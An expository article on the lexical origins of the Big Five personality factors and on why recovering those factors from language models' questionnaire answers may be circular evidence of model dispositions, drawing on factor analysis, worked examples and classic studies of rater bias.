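# Lexical-hypothesis circularity in finding human personality structure in language models

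## How the Big Five was derived from trait words

The Big Five describes human personality using five broad dimensions: Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Neuroticism (or its reverse, Emotional Stability) and Openness (also called Intellect or Culture). Psychologists derived these dimensions by analysing the everyday words that people use to describe themselves and others (John, 2008), not from a theory of the mind. More recently, researchers have given personality questionnaires to large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate new text) and looked for the same five dimensions in the answers. Finding them there may be circular, because the models' training text is full of the same trait words.

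### The lexical hypothesis and the word lists

Researchers started from words because of the lexical hypothesis, the claim that personality differences important to a community become encoded in its language, the most important ones often as single words. Saucier (1997), in *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors*, divides the hypothesis into two postulates. Attributes that are observable, distinctive and widespread tend to become single words, and the more important an attribute is, the more heavily the language represents it.

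According to the lexical hypothesis, having many near-synonyms for an attribute suggests that speakers care about it. Saucier and Goldberg (2001), in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, infer that an attribute with several words should emerge as a statistical dimension when people rate one another on those words. They add that trait words describe behaviour an acquaintance can see. The lexicon (a language's words and the relations of meaning among them) can therefore provide a framework for describing people, but not necessarily an explanation of why they differ.

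Trait words also have a practical advantage over questionnaire sentences, because a dictionary contains a finite number of them. The number of possible questionnaire sentences is practically infinite, so nobody can show that a given set is a fair sample. Francis Galton went through a dictionary in 1884, estimated that English had about a thousand words for character, and noticed that each shared much of its meaning with others. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert extracted 17,953 terms from an unabridged Webster's. They classified about 4,500 of these as stable traits and separated them from terms for passing moods, social judgements and a mixed group that included looks and talents.

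In 1967, Warren Norman used a later edition of the dictionary to expand the list to 18,125 terms, from which he isolated roughly 2,800 words for stable traits. Much of the full list is useless for research because hardly anyone knows the words. A random sample that Saucier printed includes *perhorrescing*, *untenty* and *windering*. Lewis Goldberg cut Norman's trait words to 1,710 and then to 540, and he and Saucier later settled on the 435 most familiar.

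### From ratings to factors

Researchers get data from a word list by having people rate themselves or others on each word. In the invented table below, six people rate themselves on four words, from 1 (not at all like me) to 7 (very much like me).

| | talkative | quiet | organized | messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Chloe | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Dev | 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
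| Eva | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Finn | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Each row is a person and each column is a word. People are the unit of variation here, meaning they are what differs from row to row. A correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two columns rise and fall together across the rows. *Talkative* and *quiet* correlate at −.85, and *organized* and *messy* at −.91. Correlations between words from different pairs are weak, the largest being .21 between *quiet* and *organized*. The four columns therefore hold little more information than two would.

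Factor analysis makes that observation exact. A factor is a dimension computed to summarise which ratings rise and fall together. After the analyst has put all columns on a common scale, each rating is modelled as a weighted sum:

rating of person *i* on word *j* = (loading of *j* on factor 1 × score of *i* on factor 1) + (loading of *j* on factor 2 × score of *i* on factor 2) + remainder

A loading is a number that measures how strongly a word belongs to a factor. In the invented table, two factors account for about 95 per cent of the variance, the total spread of the ratings. *Talkative* and *quiet* have loadings above .9 in size, with opposite signs, on one factor and close to zero on the other. For *organized* and *messy*, the two factors are swapped. The analyst chooses the factors' names by reading the high-loading words and deciding what they have in common, and would probably call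 these two Extraversion and Conscientiousness. Most of the studies below computed principal components, which are closely related to factors and serve the same purpose.

This procedure depends entirely on differences between rows. If all six people had given the same answers, there would be no correlations and no factors, however strongly each of them felt about being organized. A factor structure from such a table therefore describes how people differ from one another, not the psychological processes within a single person such as Ana.

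Studies in this literature often rotate the factors. Two factors span a plane, and an analyst can turn the axes in that plane without changing how well the factors reproduce the correlations. The usual method, varimax, keeps the axes at right angles and turns them so that, as far as possible, each factor has a few large loadings and many near zero. Rotated factors are easier to name. They are also more equal in size, because rotation moves variance from the largest factor to the smaller ones.

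The other tool is Tucker's congruence coefficient, which measures how alike two columns of loadings are when both studies used the same words. With loadings *x* from one study and *y* from the other,

φ = Σ*xy* / √(Σ*x*² · Σ*y*²)

If three words have loadings of .8, .7 and .1 on a factor in one study and .7, .8 and .2 on a factor in another, the congruence coefficient between the two factors is 1.14 / √(1.14 × 1.17), or about .99. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) follows the convention that values above .95 mean the factors are the same, and values from .85 to .94 mean fair similarity.

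### Five factors in one sample after another

L. L. Thurstone, a pioneer of factor analysis, applied it to trait words in 1934. He asked 1,300 raters to think of someone they knew well and underline which of 60 common adjectives they would use to describe that person. Five factors were enough to account for the correlations among the adjectives. These were not today's Big Five. In *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, his 1993 personal history of the field, Goldberg considers the 60 adjectives too haphazard a collection to have produced them.

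The Big Five grew out of Raymond Cattell's work. In the 1940s he condensed Allport and Odbert's list of about 4,500 trait terms, which was far too long to analyse by hand, into 35 scales. Each scale had two opposite ends, each described by a group of adjectives and phrases. Cattell maintained that his data contained at least a dozen factors, but other researchers who reanalysed his variables could replicate only five. The first was Donald Fiske, who used 22 of the variables in 1949.

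Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, two psychologists at a US Air Force laboratory, then tested whether the five factors would appear again with different raters. For *Recurrent Personality Factors Based on Trait Ratings* (1961), they gathered eight sets of ratings on Cattell's scales. The ratings again measured differences between people, here as judged by others. Four sets described Air Force officers and officer candidates, two described Cattell's male and female students, and two described Fiske's graduate students in clinical psychology, rated by teammates in one set and by experienced clinicians in the other. In the largest sample, 790 officer candidates lived, ate and drilled in groups of 25 to 30. For each scale, each man picked the third of his group that best fitted one end and the third that best fitted the other. Across the eight sets, raters had known the people they rated for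 between three days and more than a year.

Five factors appeared in all eight sets, and Tupes and Christal named them Surgency (roughly Extraversion), Agreeableness, Dependability, Emotional Stability and Culture. The scale running from silent to talkative loaded between .5 and .9 on Surgency in every set. Culture was the least clear factor and split in two among the female students. Tupes and Christal reported that they did most of the rotations by hand, knowing which variable was which and trying to bring the eight solutions into similar form. They acknowledged that an analyst can force a preconceived structure with a little effort. As a check, they had a computer rotate one of the eight solutions by varimax.

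Norman confirmed the five in 1963 with 20 of Cattell's scales, but he suspected that Cattell, working under the technical limits of the 1930s and 1940s, had lost some dimensions when he condensed the trait words. He compiled his own list of 2,800 trait words so that someone could look for the missing dimensions. Goldberg took this up. He was also sceptical of the five at first and preferred a rival model with three dimensions. Between about 1975 and 1985 he had many samples of people rate themselves or their peers on large sets of adjectives. He recalls that no two analyses came out exactly the same, but that he could recognise the five in each. He concluded that Norman's conjecture was wrong.

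From this work Goldberg drew a standard set of marker words, which earlier analyses had shown to load cleanly on one of the five factors. UBC Sauder's catalogue entry for the instrument, *Trait Descriptive Adjectives (TDA)*, describes 100 adjectives, 20 for each factor with ten at each pole, rated on a nine-point scale from extremely inaccurate to extremely accurate. *Kind* is a marker of Agreeableness, and *systematic* of Conscientiousness. Markers are convenient for checking whether a new data set contains the Big Five, but the test is lenient because the selection has already removed words that fall between factors. Saucier similarly argues that words collected afresh in a new language give much stronger evidence than a word list carried over from another language.

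The 435 familiar adjectives have the advantage of being chosen for familiarity, not for how they load on factors. In a 1996 paper, Saucier and Goldberg analyzed 507 self-ratings and 392 peer ratings on these words and found five factors much like those of the earlier studies. Some words did not fit within a single factor. Unconventionality, for example, fell between low Conscientiousness and high Intellect, and persistence fell between Extraversion and Conscientiousness.

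### How the choice of words shapes the result

Peabody and Goldberg (1989) judged that the selection of variables is by far the strongest influence on any factor structure. The fifth factor illustrates this. Cattell had written scales for intellect, but in his important 1947 studies he replaced them with an intelligence test, which he later dropped too. With hardly any words for intellect in the data, Tupes and Christal interpreted the remaining factor as Culture. When Goldberg put such words back, the factor looked like Intellect.

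Saucier's 1997 study is the most direct test in English of how the choice of words affects the factors. He began with more than 3,000 adjectives for people, had judges rate how often they encountered each one as a description of a person, and kept the 500 most familiar. Fifteen graduate students sorted these into dispositions (*creative*, *stubborn*), temporary states (*anxious*, *exhausted*), social evaluations (*admirable*, *wonderful*) and physical appearance (*skinny*, *tall*). 700 adults rated themselves on all 500 words, and another 201 people described an acquaintance. Saucier ran the same analysis on four subsets of the words, extracting from two to ten factors each time, so any change in the factors had to come from the words because the people stayed the same.

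With 239 words for dispositions and states, five factors were comparatively stable, and they were recognisably the Big Five. These are some of the words that loaded highest, with their loadings among the 700 self-raters:

| Factor | Positive end | Negative end |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | outgoing .52, assertive .49 | shy −.54, bashful −.52 |
| Agreeableness | kind-hearted .66, caring .64 | selfish −.44, arrogant −.43 |
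| Conscientiousness | organized .50, thorough .48 | childish −.38, noisy −.37 |
| Emotional Stability | relaxed .65, happy .64 | sad −.65, troubled −.65 |
| Intellect | smart .69, intelligent .69 | uneducated −.40, ignorant −.31 |

Seven factors were more stable than five, both with all 500 words and with the 455 left after removing physical terms. One new factor was attractiveness (*beautiful*, *glamorous*, but also *charming*), and another consisted mostly of insults such as *evil* and *good-for-nothing*. Saucier suspected that the insult factor partly reflects rarity, because *homeless* and *blind*, which also apply to few people, loaded on it too. This factor also disappeared from the self-ratings when he skipped a step that evens out differences in how individuals use the rating scale.

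The number five depends in part on a decision, going back to Allport and Odbert, not to count moods and value judgements as personality. Saucier (2009), in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*, reviewed eight studies in seven languages that had included evaluative and emotional words. None of them reproduced the Big Five, and six recurrent factors described them better. Even narrower word lists yielded a six-factor structure in several languages, including Hungarian and Italian.

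Three broad factors replicate much better. When Saucier extracted only three from the 1997 data, they resembled Extraversion, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness. The versions from the four word lists correlated at .95 or higher on average. He also found counterparts of these three factors in lexical studies of nine languages.

The 435 adjectives show the same gradient. Cutler and Condon recomputed the 1996 analysis from the original ratings and reproduced it almost exactly. The five components together explain 22.4 per cent of the variance. If the 435 words were unrelated, five components would explain only a few per cent by chance. Still, over three quarters of the variation in single-word ratings lies outside the Big Five. Some of this is error, and some is real difference in narrower traits or specific to single words.

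The five factors are also not equally robust. When Cutler and Condon extracted and rotated only three components, they matched the published Agreeableness, Extraversion and Conscientiousness with congruences of .99, .97 and .94, and adding a fourth and fifth barely changed the first two or three. Rotation also makes the smaller factors look more substantial. Varimax reduces the largest component's share of the variance explained by the five from 31.7 to 26.8 per cent, and the difference goes to the third, fourth and fifth. A new source of data that yields two or three of the five has therefore recovered the part of the structure expected to survive, and failing to find Neuroticism or Openness is weaker evidence against the five-factor structure than failing to find Extraversion would be.

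### Words as vectors

A language model is trained on text, without any ratings. It predicts the missing or next word in a passage, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. The model stores each word, or piece of a longer word, as a vector, which is a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers (1,024 in the model that Cutler and Condon mainly used). Words that fit the same gaps end up with similar vectors, so *kind* lies close to *caring* even though nobody has labelled them as related. Newer models also recompute the vector for each sentence, so *patient* as a trait has a different vector from *patient* in a hospital. Placed side by side, the vectors of several adjectives form a table like that of Ana and Ben, with one column for each word, but the rows are vector dimensions instead of people. Cutler and Condon used the same arithmetic to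 calculate correlations, factors and loadings from such a table when they reanalysed the 435 adjectives with a language model.

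## Why finding the Big Five in a language model may be circular

If a factor analysis of a language model's answers yields the Big Five, it may only be recovering what the trait words have in common. The result would not by itself show that the model has a personality structured like a human one.

### The argument in steps

1. The Big Five summarises which trait words people apply together when they rate themselves or others.
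2. Which words people apply together depends partly on what the words mean. Anyone who calls a colleague *kind* will probably also call her *caring*, because the two words mean nearly the same.
3. A language model learns from text which trait words are close in meaning and which ones writers use of the same person.
4. That knowledge can be enough to make a model's answers rise and fall together in five groups, even if nothing else the model does follows those groups.
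5. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.
6. Therefore, five factors in a model's answers about trait words are weak evidence that the model has dispositions along those five lines.

A disposition is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way, such as giving in when a user pushes back. The conclusion concerns only what we can learn from a factor structure about the model's dispositions, and it leaves open whether the model has any.

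The first premise restates how the Big Five came about. *Observer Bias*, by a critic of the method, makes the point more sharply, arguing that the lexical approach analyses relations among words for behaviour, not behaviour itself. Few people would dispute the second premise as long as it includes the word "partly". It is harder to determine how large that part is in humans, a question psychologists studied by having people rate strangers. The third premise follows from how training works. The fourth and fifth are less obvious.

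### Who has made the argument

Parts of this argument appear in works with quite different aims. Cutler and Condon come closest to the central premise. They accept that a language model's data reflect the structure of meaning instead of judgements about behaviour. They see no problem with this, because they take the essence of the lexical hypothesis to be that the two structures are the same. They even regard Thurstone's adjective checklist as a kind of language data, since ticking a word amounts to producing a statement about someone's personality.

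This is reasonable for Cutler and Condon's purpose of mapping the personality vocabulary, since a model trained on an enormous amount of text is a good instrument for that. The inference becomes circular only when someone takes the map as a description of the model.

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, reach a similar position by examining a model's internal activity. They had Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, write responses in character for both ends of 385 trait scales such as joyful–miserable. For each scale, they took the difference between the model's average internal activity at the two ends, which gave a vector. They then correlated the scales with one another, first across the dimensions of these vectors and then across human ratings of about 2,000 fictional characters. The two sets of correlations agreed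 at .77, and Geng and colleagues read this as evidence that the structure is "latent in language", available to any capable learner. They add that this match does not establish that the model uses the structure.

Critics have questioned what personality tests measure in language models. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) cites a suggestion by Romero and colleagues that a model's answers to these tests might mainly reflect a probability distribution over words. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) warns of "measurement phantoms", statistical regularities that researchers mistake for psychological phenomena. In one of Lin's examples, a model endorses *I feel anxious in social situations* because of which words occur together in text, without any process resembling anxiety.

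In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) mention the complaint that the Big Five covers only traits tied to natural language, but reply that this can be an advantage with a language model. They wanted models to play characters, which mostly requires knowing the words well. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the lexical hypothesis to choose a questionnaire, word the prompts that give a model a personality, and choose a way to assess the text it then writes. This is convenient, but it means the prompts, the questionnaire and the assessment all rest on the same vocabulary.

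### Three routes by which the factors can enter

The five-factor structure in a model's answers can come from the meanings of the words, the choice of items, or psychology texts in the training data. A study can rule out one of these sources without ruling out the others.

Word meaning is the most general source of circularity. A model that has learned that *kind* is close in meaning to *caring* and opposed to *cruel* will tend to give ratings that fit those meanings, whoever it is describing. In *The use of ChatGPT for personality research* (de Winter, Driessen and Dodou, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 invented 2,000 short character sketches, and a later version rated each character on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. As their meanings would lead us to expect, *is outgoing, sociable* loaded .97 on one component and *is reserved* loaded −.97 on the same one.

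Removing synonyms does not rule out circularity. Geng and colleagues dropped every comparison between scales that human raters treat as more or less interchangeable, and the agreement fell only from .77 to .71. They conclude that near-synonyms are not the main cause of the agreement, which seems right. But a model can also learn from text which *different* qualities writers attribute to the same person, for instance that a forgiving character is likely to be cheerful, and this is still knowledge of how people use trait words.

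The choice of items can produce five factors almost by itself. The questionnaire that de Winter and colleagues used has two items for each of the five traits, usually worded as opposites. If the two items in each pair correlate at −.8 and the pairs are uncorrelated with one another, five components explain 90 per cent of the variance. In people's ratings on the 435 familiar adjectives, five components explained less than a quarter.

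Preselected marker words carry the same risk. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (Suh, Moon and colleagues, 2024) combined Goldberg's 100 markers with stories that GPT-4 had written to fit Big Five descriptions, so the five traits shaped both the words and the stories in the analysis. *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) clustered 2,818 trait adjectives by their vectors, without such preselection, and did not find a coherent set of traits.

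Finally, the training data include textbooks, articles and websites that explain the Big Five and print its questionnaires, often with the scoring key. Lin lists this as a threat to validity, because a model's answers may reflect memorised associations if the items appear word for word in text gathered from the web. A model might then answer *I leave my belongings around* consistently with *I make a mess of things* because both appeared in a list headed Conscientiousness in its training data.

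This route is difficult to distinguish from the one through meaning. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) tested whether models could identify the trait or value that an item measures. The models did much better on items from established questionnaires than on newer ones that pair an everyday scenario with a response. On the scenario items they were close to chance, with scores of .05 to .11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Memory of published questionnaires could explain the gap. But a separate program that only compares the meanings of sentences also sorted the established items well and the scenario items poorly, so the wording of the established items may reveal what they measure even to a model that has never seen the scoring key.

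### A worked example with six adjectives

The fourth premise is that knowledge of words can be enough to produce factors. An invented example shows when this is true. The adjectives *kind*, *caring* and *gentle* form one group, and *organized*, *thorough* and *tidy* form another. Semantic similarity (how close two words are in meaning, as judged by people or computed from text) is .6 between words in the same group and 0 between words in different groups.

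Give each word *j* a vector **u**ⱼ of length 1, and let the similarity of two words be the product **u**ⱼ · **u**ₖ. Now imagine a respondent with no personality at all. For each new answer sheet it picks a random direction **g** in this space of meanings and rates every word by how far the word points that way:

answer on word *j* = **g** · **u**ⱼ

On one sheet the direction may favour the *kind* group, on the next it may run against both groups, and so on. If the coordinates of **g** are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then over many sheets

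average of (**g** · **u**ⱼ)(**g** · **u**ₖ) = **u**ⱼ · **u**ₖ

The correlations among the answers are therefore the similarities among the words. Factor analysis summarises these correlations by their eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the variance one component accounts for, where a single word has a variance of 1. Three words that correlate at .6 have one eigenvalue of 1 + .6 + .6 = 2.2 and two of 1 − .6 = 0.4. The two groups together have two eigenvalues of 2.2 and four of 0.4. Two factors explain 4.4 of the 6 units of variance, or 73 per cent. An analyst would call these factors Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, although the respondent has neither trait.

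The result changes completely if something else varies between the sheets, even though the six words and their meanings stay the same.

| What differs between answer sheets | Correlation within a group | Correlation between groups | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions of meaning | .6 | 0 | 2.2, 2.2, four of 0.4 |
| The same, but kindness and orderliness correlate at .5 | .6 | .3 | 3.1, 1.3, four of 0.4 |
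| Independent noise on each word | 0 | 0 | six of 1 |
| Overall favourability | 1 | 1 | 6, five of 0 |

A model that rates itself *kind* on every sheet, with only random variation between sheets, belongs in the noise row. Its answers contain no factors, even if it understands all six words perfectly and is in fact kind. If the sheets differ only in how flattering they are, the ratings of all six words vary together and there is one factor.

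In general, ignoring noise, the covariance of two answers is **u**ⱼᵀ Σ **u**ₖ, where Σ is a table of how much the sheets vary along each direction of meaning and which directions vary together. The vectors **u** come from the lexicon, but Σ depends on who or what fills in the sheets. The lexicon therefore shapes how answers covary but doesn't produce the variation itself.

Each row of the table has a rough counterpart in research. Cutler and Condon compute correlations between word vectors, which measure similarity in meaning. This is close to the random-directions case, but with no respondents. In the study by de Winter and colleagues, the variation came from invented characters. The items produced five clear components, but the correlations among traits depended on the characters. Extraversion and Conscientiousness correlated at −.26, against .21 in published human data, and the correlations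 among traits shifted when the researchers had GPT-4 write different sets of characters.

Favourability becomes prominent when models are compared with one another. Lin describes how training models to be agreeable can push their answers toward the socially desirable end, collapsing different traits into one general factor. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports a single dominant dimension across 50 models, partly associated with social desirability. In *Personality Without Persons*, four of the Big Five collapsed into one factor across 244 models. All of these models presumably know what the trait words mean, so knowing the meanings does not guarantee five factors.

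### How much a match should change anyone's mind

The fifth premise is a statement about probabilities, and Bayes' rule makes it exact. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that someone gives a 20 per cent chance to the hypothesis that a model has dispositions along the five lines, and an 80 per cent chance to the hypothesis that it merely knows the words. Suppose further that a certain study would find five factors with probability .9 if the dispositions exist and .8 if there is only word knowledge. After the study finds five factors, the probability of dispositions is

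(.9 × .2) / (.9 × .2 + .8 × .8) = .18 / .82 ≈ .22

Finding the factors has raised the belief from 20 to 22 per cent, while failing to find them would have lowered it to 11 per cent.

Ten studies that use the same questionnaire on models with much the same training text are not independent, because the same words could produce all ten results. If all ten found the factors, they would therefore raise the belief less than ten independent studies with these probabilities, which would bring it to about 45 per cent.

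The outcome depends heavily on the figure of .8, so someone arguing that the model has a personality should challenge that figure. If word knowledge alone would produce five factors with a probability of only .3, the same finding would raise the belief from 20 to 43 per cent. The right figure differs between studies. It should be high for a ten-item questionnaire made of opposites and answered for a varied set of characters, and much lower for hundreds of unselected adjectives.

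Researchers can estimate part of this circularity by calculating how much similarity chance would produce. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compared the factors in simulated answers with those in human answers. For a 17-item questionnaire with three factors, the average congruence coefficient was .859, conventionally considered fair similarity, while the average expected by chance was .764. Answers consistent with the meanings of the items would presumably score above chance, so evidence for dispositions has to show higher congruence than those answers would produce.

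### Three explanations

"The model has the Big Five" can mean several things. It helps to distinguish three explanations for a factor structure in a model's answers.

According to the *word-knowledge explanation*, the model shows the structure only because it knows which trait words go together. This knowledge can be rich. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), models used individual people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire to predict their answers to other scales. The models reproduced the correlations among the human traits much better than semantic similarity did, and nearly as well as algorithms trained on the data. The paper credits them with genuine psychological reasoning. But the data described people, so the results show what the models know about human personality, and a model could have this knowledge without having the same personality structure itself.

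The *learned-disposition explanation* goes further, holding that the model learned trait concepts from text and that its own behaviour has come to be organised along them. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) hypothesises that training text with many imperatives, such as technical documentation, might lead a model to write assertively, which personality classifiers would score as high Extraversion. Text with a varied vocabulary, such as literature, might raise its Openness. However, a classifier trained on human writing relies on the word associations it learned there, so a high score could come from style alone. To support this explanation, a study would have to show that the model acts differently in situations where the trait matters.

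On the *independent-structure explanation*, the model's behaviour has dimensions that come from something other than the vocabulary, whether or not they match the Big Five. They might come from post-training (training after the initial learning from text, which shapes a model into an assistant). *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports five factors in the models' repeated answers to a questionnaire written for models. These include a broad "good assistant" factor called Responsiveness, as well as Guardedness and Verbosity. None of the five correlated reliably with Big Five scores, so finding five factors is not evidence of the Big Five. The answers are still self-descriptions in words, so these factors are only candidates for independent structure.

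The explanations can be true at the same time. Post-training could give a model a real tendency to agree with people, while its answers about sociability reflect only the meaning of the word *outgoing*.

The definition of a disposition is open to argument. Zierahn and colleagues list six features of a human trait: it is an internal factor, is stable over time, is consistent across situations, differs between individuals, influences behaviour and usefully summarises it. They judge that models meet none of the six fully. Lin adopts a requirement from the measurement theorist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists in whatever takes the test, and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. A factor structure cannot show that either condition holds. Distinguishing between the explanations requires evidence from behaviour, internal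 activations or training.

### Does an origin in language make a disposition unreal?

A child who grows up on stories about honest people may become honest, and we would still call her honesty real. Likewise, if training on text has made a model reliably considerate, then it is considerate in the sense that matters to the people who use it. The objection is sound: a model's traits need not be mere words just because it learned them from words. Romero and colleagues' remark about a probability distribution over words does not show that the traits are mere words either. A language model does everything through such a distribution, including refusing a request or flattering a user, so the description fits a model with dispositions as well as one without.

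The objection does not refute the circularity argument, however, because that argument's conclusion is about evidence. Under the lexical hypothesis, people differed first and then developed words for their differences, whereas the words existed before any language model. If a model's answers match the vocabulary, that may be because the model has dispositions or because it has copied the record of human ones, and we cannot tell which from the match alone.

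People differ from models less sharply than this suggests, because children also learn the words for character while their characters are forming. The forum post *Which personality traits are real* questions how real traits can be, even in humans, when they are derived from ratings on such abstract adjectives. But the evidence for human traits goes beyond the factor structure. De Winter and colleagues note that people's questionnaire scores correlate with job performance and health-related behaviour. Zierahn and colleagues find mixed evidence for models. Personalities that researchers induce by prompting affect some tasks, but self-reported traits often fail to predict behaviour.

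One way to restore the human order, in which trait words supposedly followed behaviour, would be to start from a different vocabulary. *A Lexical Approach to Identifying Dimensions of Organizational Culture* did this for organisations, beginning with the words people use to distinguish them. Zierahn and colleagues mention similar taxonomies for conversational agents, and one of the teams behind them concluded that the Big Five does not adequately describe an agent's personality. Words that users coin for models would follow the models' behaviour, but the next generation of models would then learn those words from text as well.

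## What human studies showed about word meaning and trait ratings

Psychologists also faced this difficulty with human raters. From the 1960s onwards, they tried to separate what raters know about a person from what they know about the trait words. They first removed as much knowledge of the person as they could and checked whether the five factors still appeared.

### Ratings of strangers

Passini and Norman (1966) had 84 students rate people they had never met before, after less than 15 minutes together without speaking. Each row of the data was a person rated, as in the Air Force studies, and the five factors still appeared. The raters had little chance to learn whether a stranger keeps promises or lies awake worrying, so they must have supplied much of the pattern themselves.

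Norman and Goldberg compared the strangers with 73 Peace Corps trainees who had known one another for three months. Both groups' ratings produced the same factors, so an analyst could not have told from the loadings alone which group knew the people they were rating. But the trainees agreed more with one another about who was high or low on a trait, and their ratings were closer to people's self-ratings.

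The invented respondent with six adjectives helps to explain why the factors stayed the same while agreement changed. Suppose that two raters answer as that respondent did, except that each direction of meaning is now their impression of a particular person. A share *w* of the variance in their impressions comes from something both have noticed about the person, and the rest is private guesswork. With **u**ⱼ again standing for the vector of word *j*, and correlations taken across the people rated,

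correlation of words *j* and *k* in one rater's answers = **u**ⱼ · **u**ₖ

correlation between the two raters on word *j* = *w*

The share *w* does not appear in the first line, so a rater who guesses produces the same factors as one who has known the people being rated for years, provided that both use the words consistently. Agreement between the raters depends only on *w*. Knowing the language cannot produce agreement, because knowing that *kind* resembles *caring* does not tell either rater which of two strangers is kinder.

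For real strangers, *w* is small but probably not zero. In 1989 David Watson repeated the design with 250 students and found that strangers' ratings agreed to some extent with self-ratings. Strangers can see each other's clothes, posture and smiles, and some of these cues may be informative. The 1966 result therefore doesn't show that word meaning alone is enough to produce the five factors, and testing that requires a study with no people to rate.

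### Judgements about the words alone

D'Andrade (1965) asked raters to judge how similar trait words were in meaning, and Hakel (1969) asked raters to estimate how likely a person with one trait was to have another. Neither group was describing a particular person, so the data contained no differences between people being described. Both researchers still recovered factors resembling the Big Five from these judgements about pairs of words.

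Hakel's result is the clearest human evidence for the fourth step of the circularity argument, that knowledge of words can be enough to produce the factors. But his raters had spent their lives among people, and some of their beliefs about which traits go together may have come from that experience. If so, the table of their judgements was a second-hand summary of real personalities.

Colour names offer a useful comparison. When sighted people judge how similar colours are, their judgements fit a circle, with red next to orange and opposite green. Judgements about the *names* of colours yield the same circle, even from people who are colour-blind. Colour-blind people have evidently learned the arrangement without seeing all the distinctions it contains, so their judgements don't show that they see red and green as other people do. The circle is still more than a fiction of language, since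 it describes what most people see quite well.

### The systematic distortion hypothesis

The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade proposed the systematic distortion hypothesis, which holds that people who rate others from memory report which behaviours are similar in meaning, mistaking this for which behaviours occurred together. If so, the traits that psychologists find in such ratings would largely be products of the raters' language.

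Researchers test the hypothesis by comparing three tables that cover the same pairs of behaviours. For the first, observers record what each person does as it happens, and the researchers correlate the counts of different behaviours across people. For the second, the same observers later rate the same people from memory, and the researchers correlate the ratings. For the third, raters judge how similar the behaviours in each pair are in meaning. Eight behaviours form 28 pairs, so each table has 28 numbers. The researchers correlate the numbers in one table with those in another to measure how alike the tables are.

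Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed seven studies of this kind in 1979. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, summarise the results with three averages:

| Tables compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Remembered ratings and similarity of meaning | .75 |
| Counted behaviour and similarity of meaning | .26 |
| Counted behaviour and remembered ratings | .25 |

The remembered ratings thus matched similarities in word meaning far more closely than they matched the observers' own records. Shweder and D'Andrade denied that stable differences between people are organised into traits, though not that such differences exist. They suspected that observers with too much to remember fill the gaps using the meanings of words. Shweder also suggested that ordinary adults lack a concept of correlation.

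The oldest data show why the hypothesis was plausible. In a 1931 study, Theodore Newcomb had summer camp staff record the behaviour of 30 boys and rate the boys afterwards. Among five behaviours related to being outgoing, the recorded counts correlated with one another at .16 on average, and the ratings at .76. For example, boys who loudly expressed delight or disapproval were hardly more likely than others to talk a lot at table (.08), but the ratings of the two behaviours were almost interchangeable (.92).

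Newcomb also found that his raters agreed about as well on behaviours that only one or none of them had seen, such as how a boy made his bed (.64), as on behaviours that many had seen (.71). He reasoned that if guesses agree this well, agreement on the other behaviours cannot be worth much. Romer and Revelle prefer the explanation that the raters extended what they had seen to what they had not, which is sensible if people are at all consistent. Either way, two raters who agree about a boy share some information about him, but it may be a single general impression that both applied to the whole form using the same vocabulary.

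The ratings did carry information about the boys, correlating with the counts at .41 on average across boys. This is consistent with the low match between tables, because a rater can be moderately right about who talks most and who boasts most while exaggerating how closely talking and boasting go together.

### Whether counting hid the pattern

Jack Block, Daniel Weiss and Avril Thorne replied to Shweder and D'Andrade in 1979. They pointed out that the way a researcher defines behaviours affects how strongly the behaviours correlate, so a poor match between tables need not be the raters' fault. They also objected that a count of acts is too crude to measure a complex psychological concept, and that nobody had adequately defined "similarity of meaning". Shweder and D'Andrade accepted the point about counts but thought it irrelevant. They answered that they were not trying to build a personality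 test, and that without a simple, direct record of behaviour no one could tell whether people remembered it accurately.

Romer and Revelle examined how such a record affects the correlations. Observers usually give a 1 to the category that fits an act best and a 0 to every other. Someone who offers encouragement is also, to a degree, giving praise, but the record contains only one of the two. Because an act counted in one category is left out of others close in meaning, their counts can't rise together as they should.

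A set of eight interpersonal traits shows how large the effect is. The traits lie on a circle in the order dominant, arrogant, cold, introverted, submissive, unassuming, warm, extraverted, and back to dominant. Neighbours are close in meaning and traits across the circle are opposites. Suppose that an observer sees one clear example of each. Under one scheme she ticks the best category. Under the other she scores all eight, from 2 for the best through 1 for its neighbours down to −2 for its opposite. Correlating the categories across the eight acts gives:

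| Pair of traits | Theoretical correlation | Ticking one category | Scoring all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours (dominant, arrogant) | .71 | −.14 | .67 |
| Two places apart (dominant, cold) | 0 | −.14 | 0 |
| Three places apart (dominant, introverted) | −.71 | −.14 | −.67 |
| Opposites (dominant, submissive) | −1 | −.14 | −1 |

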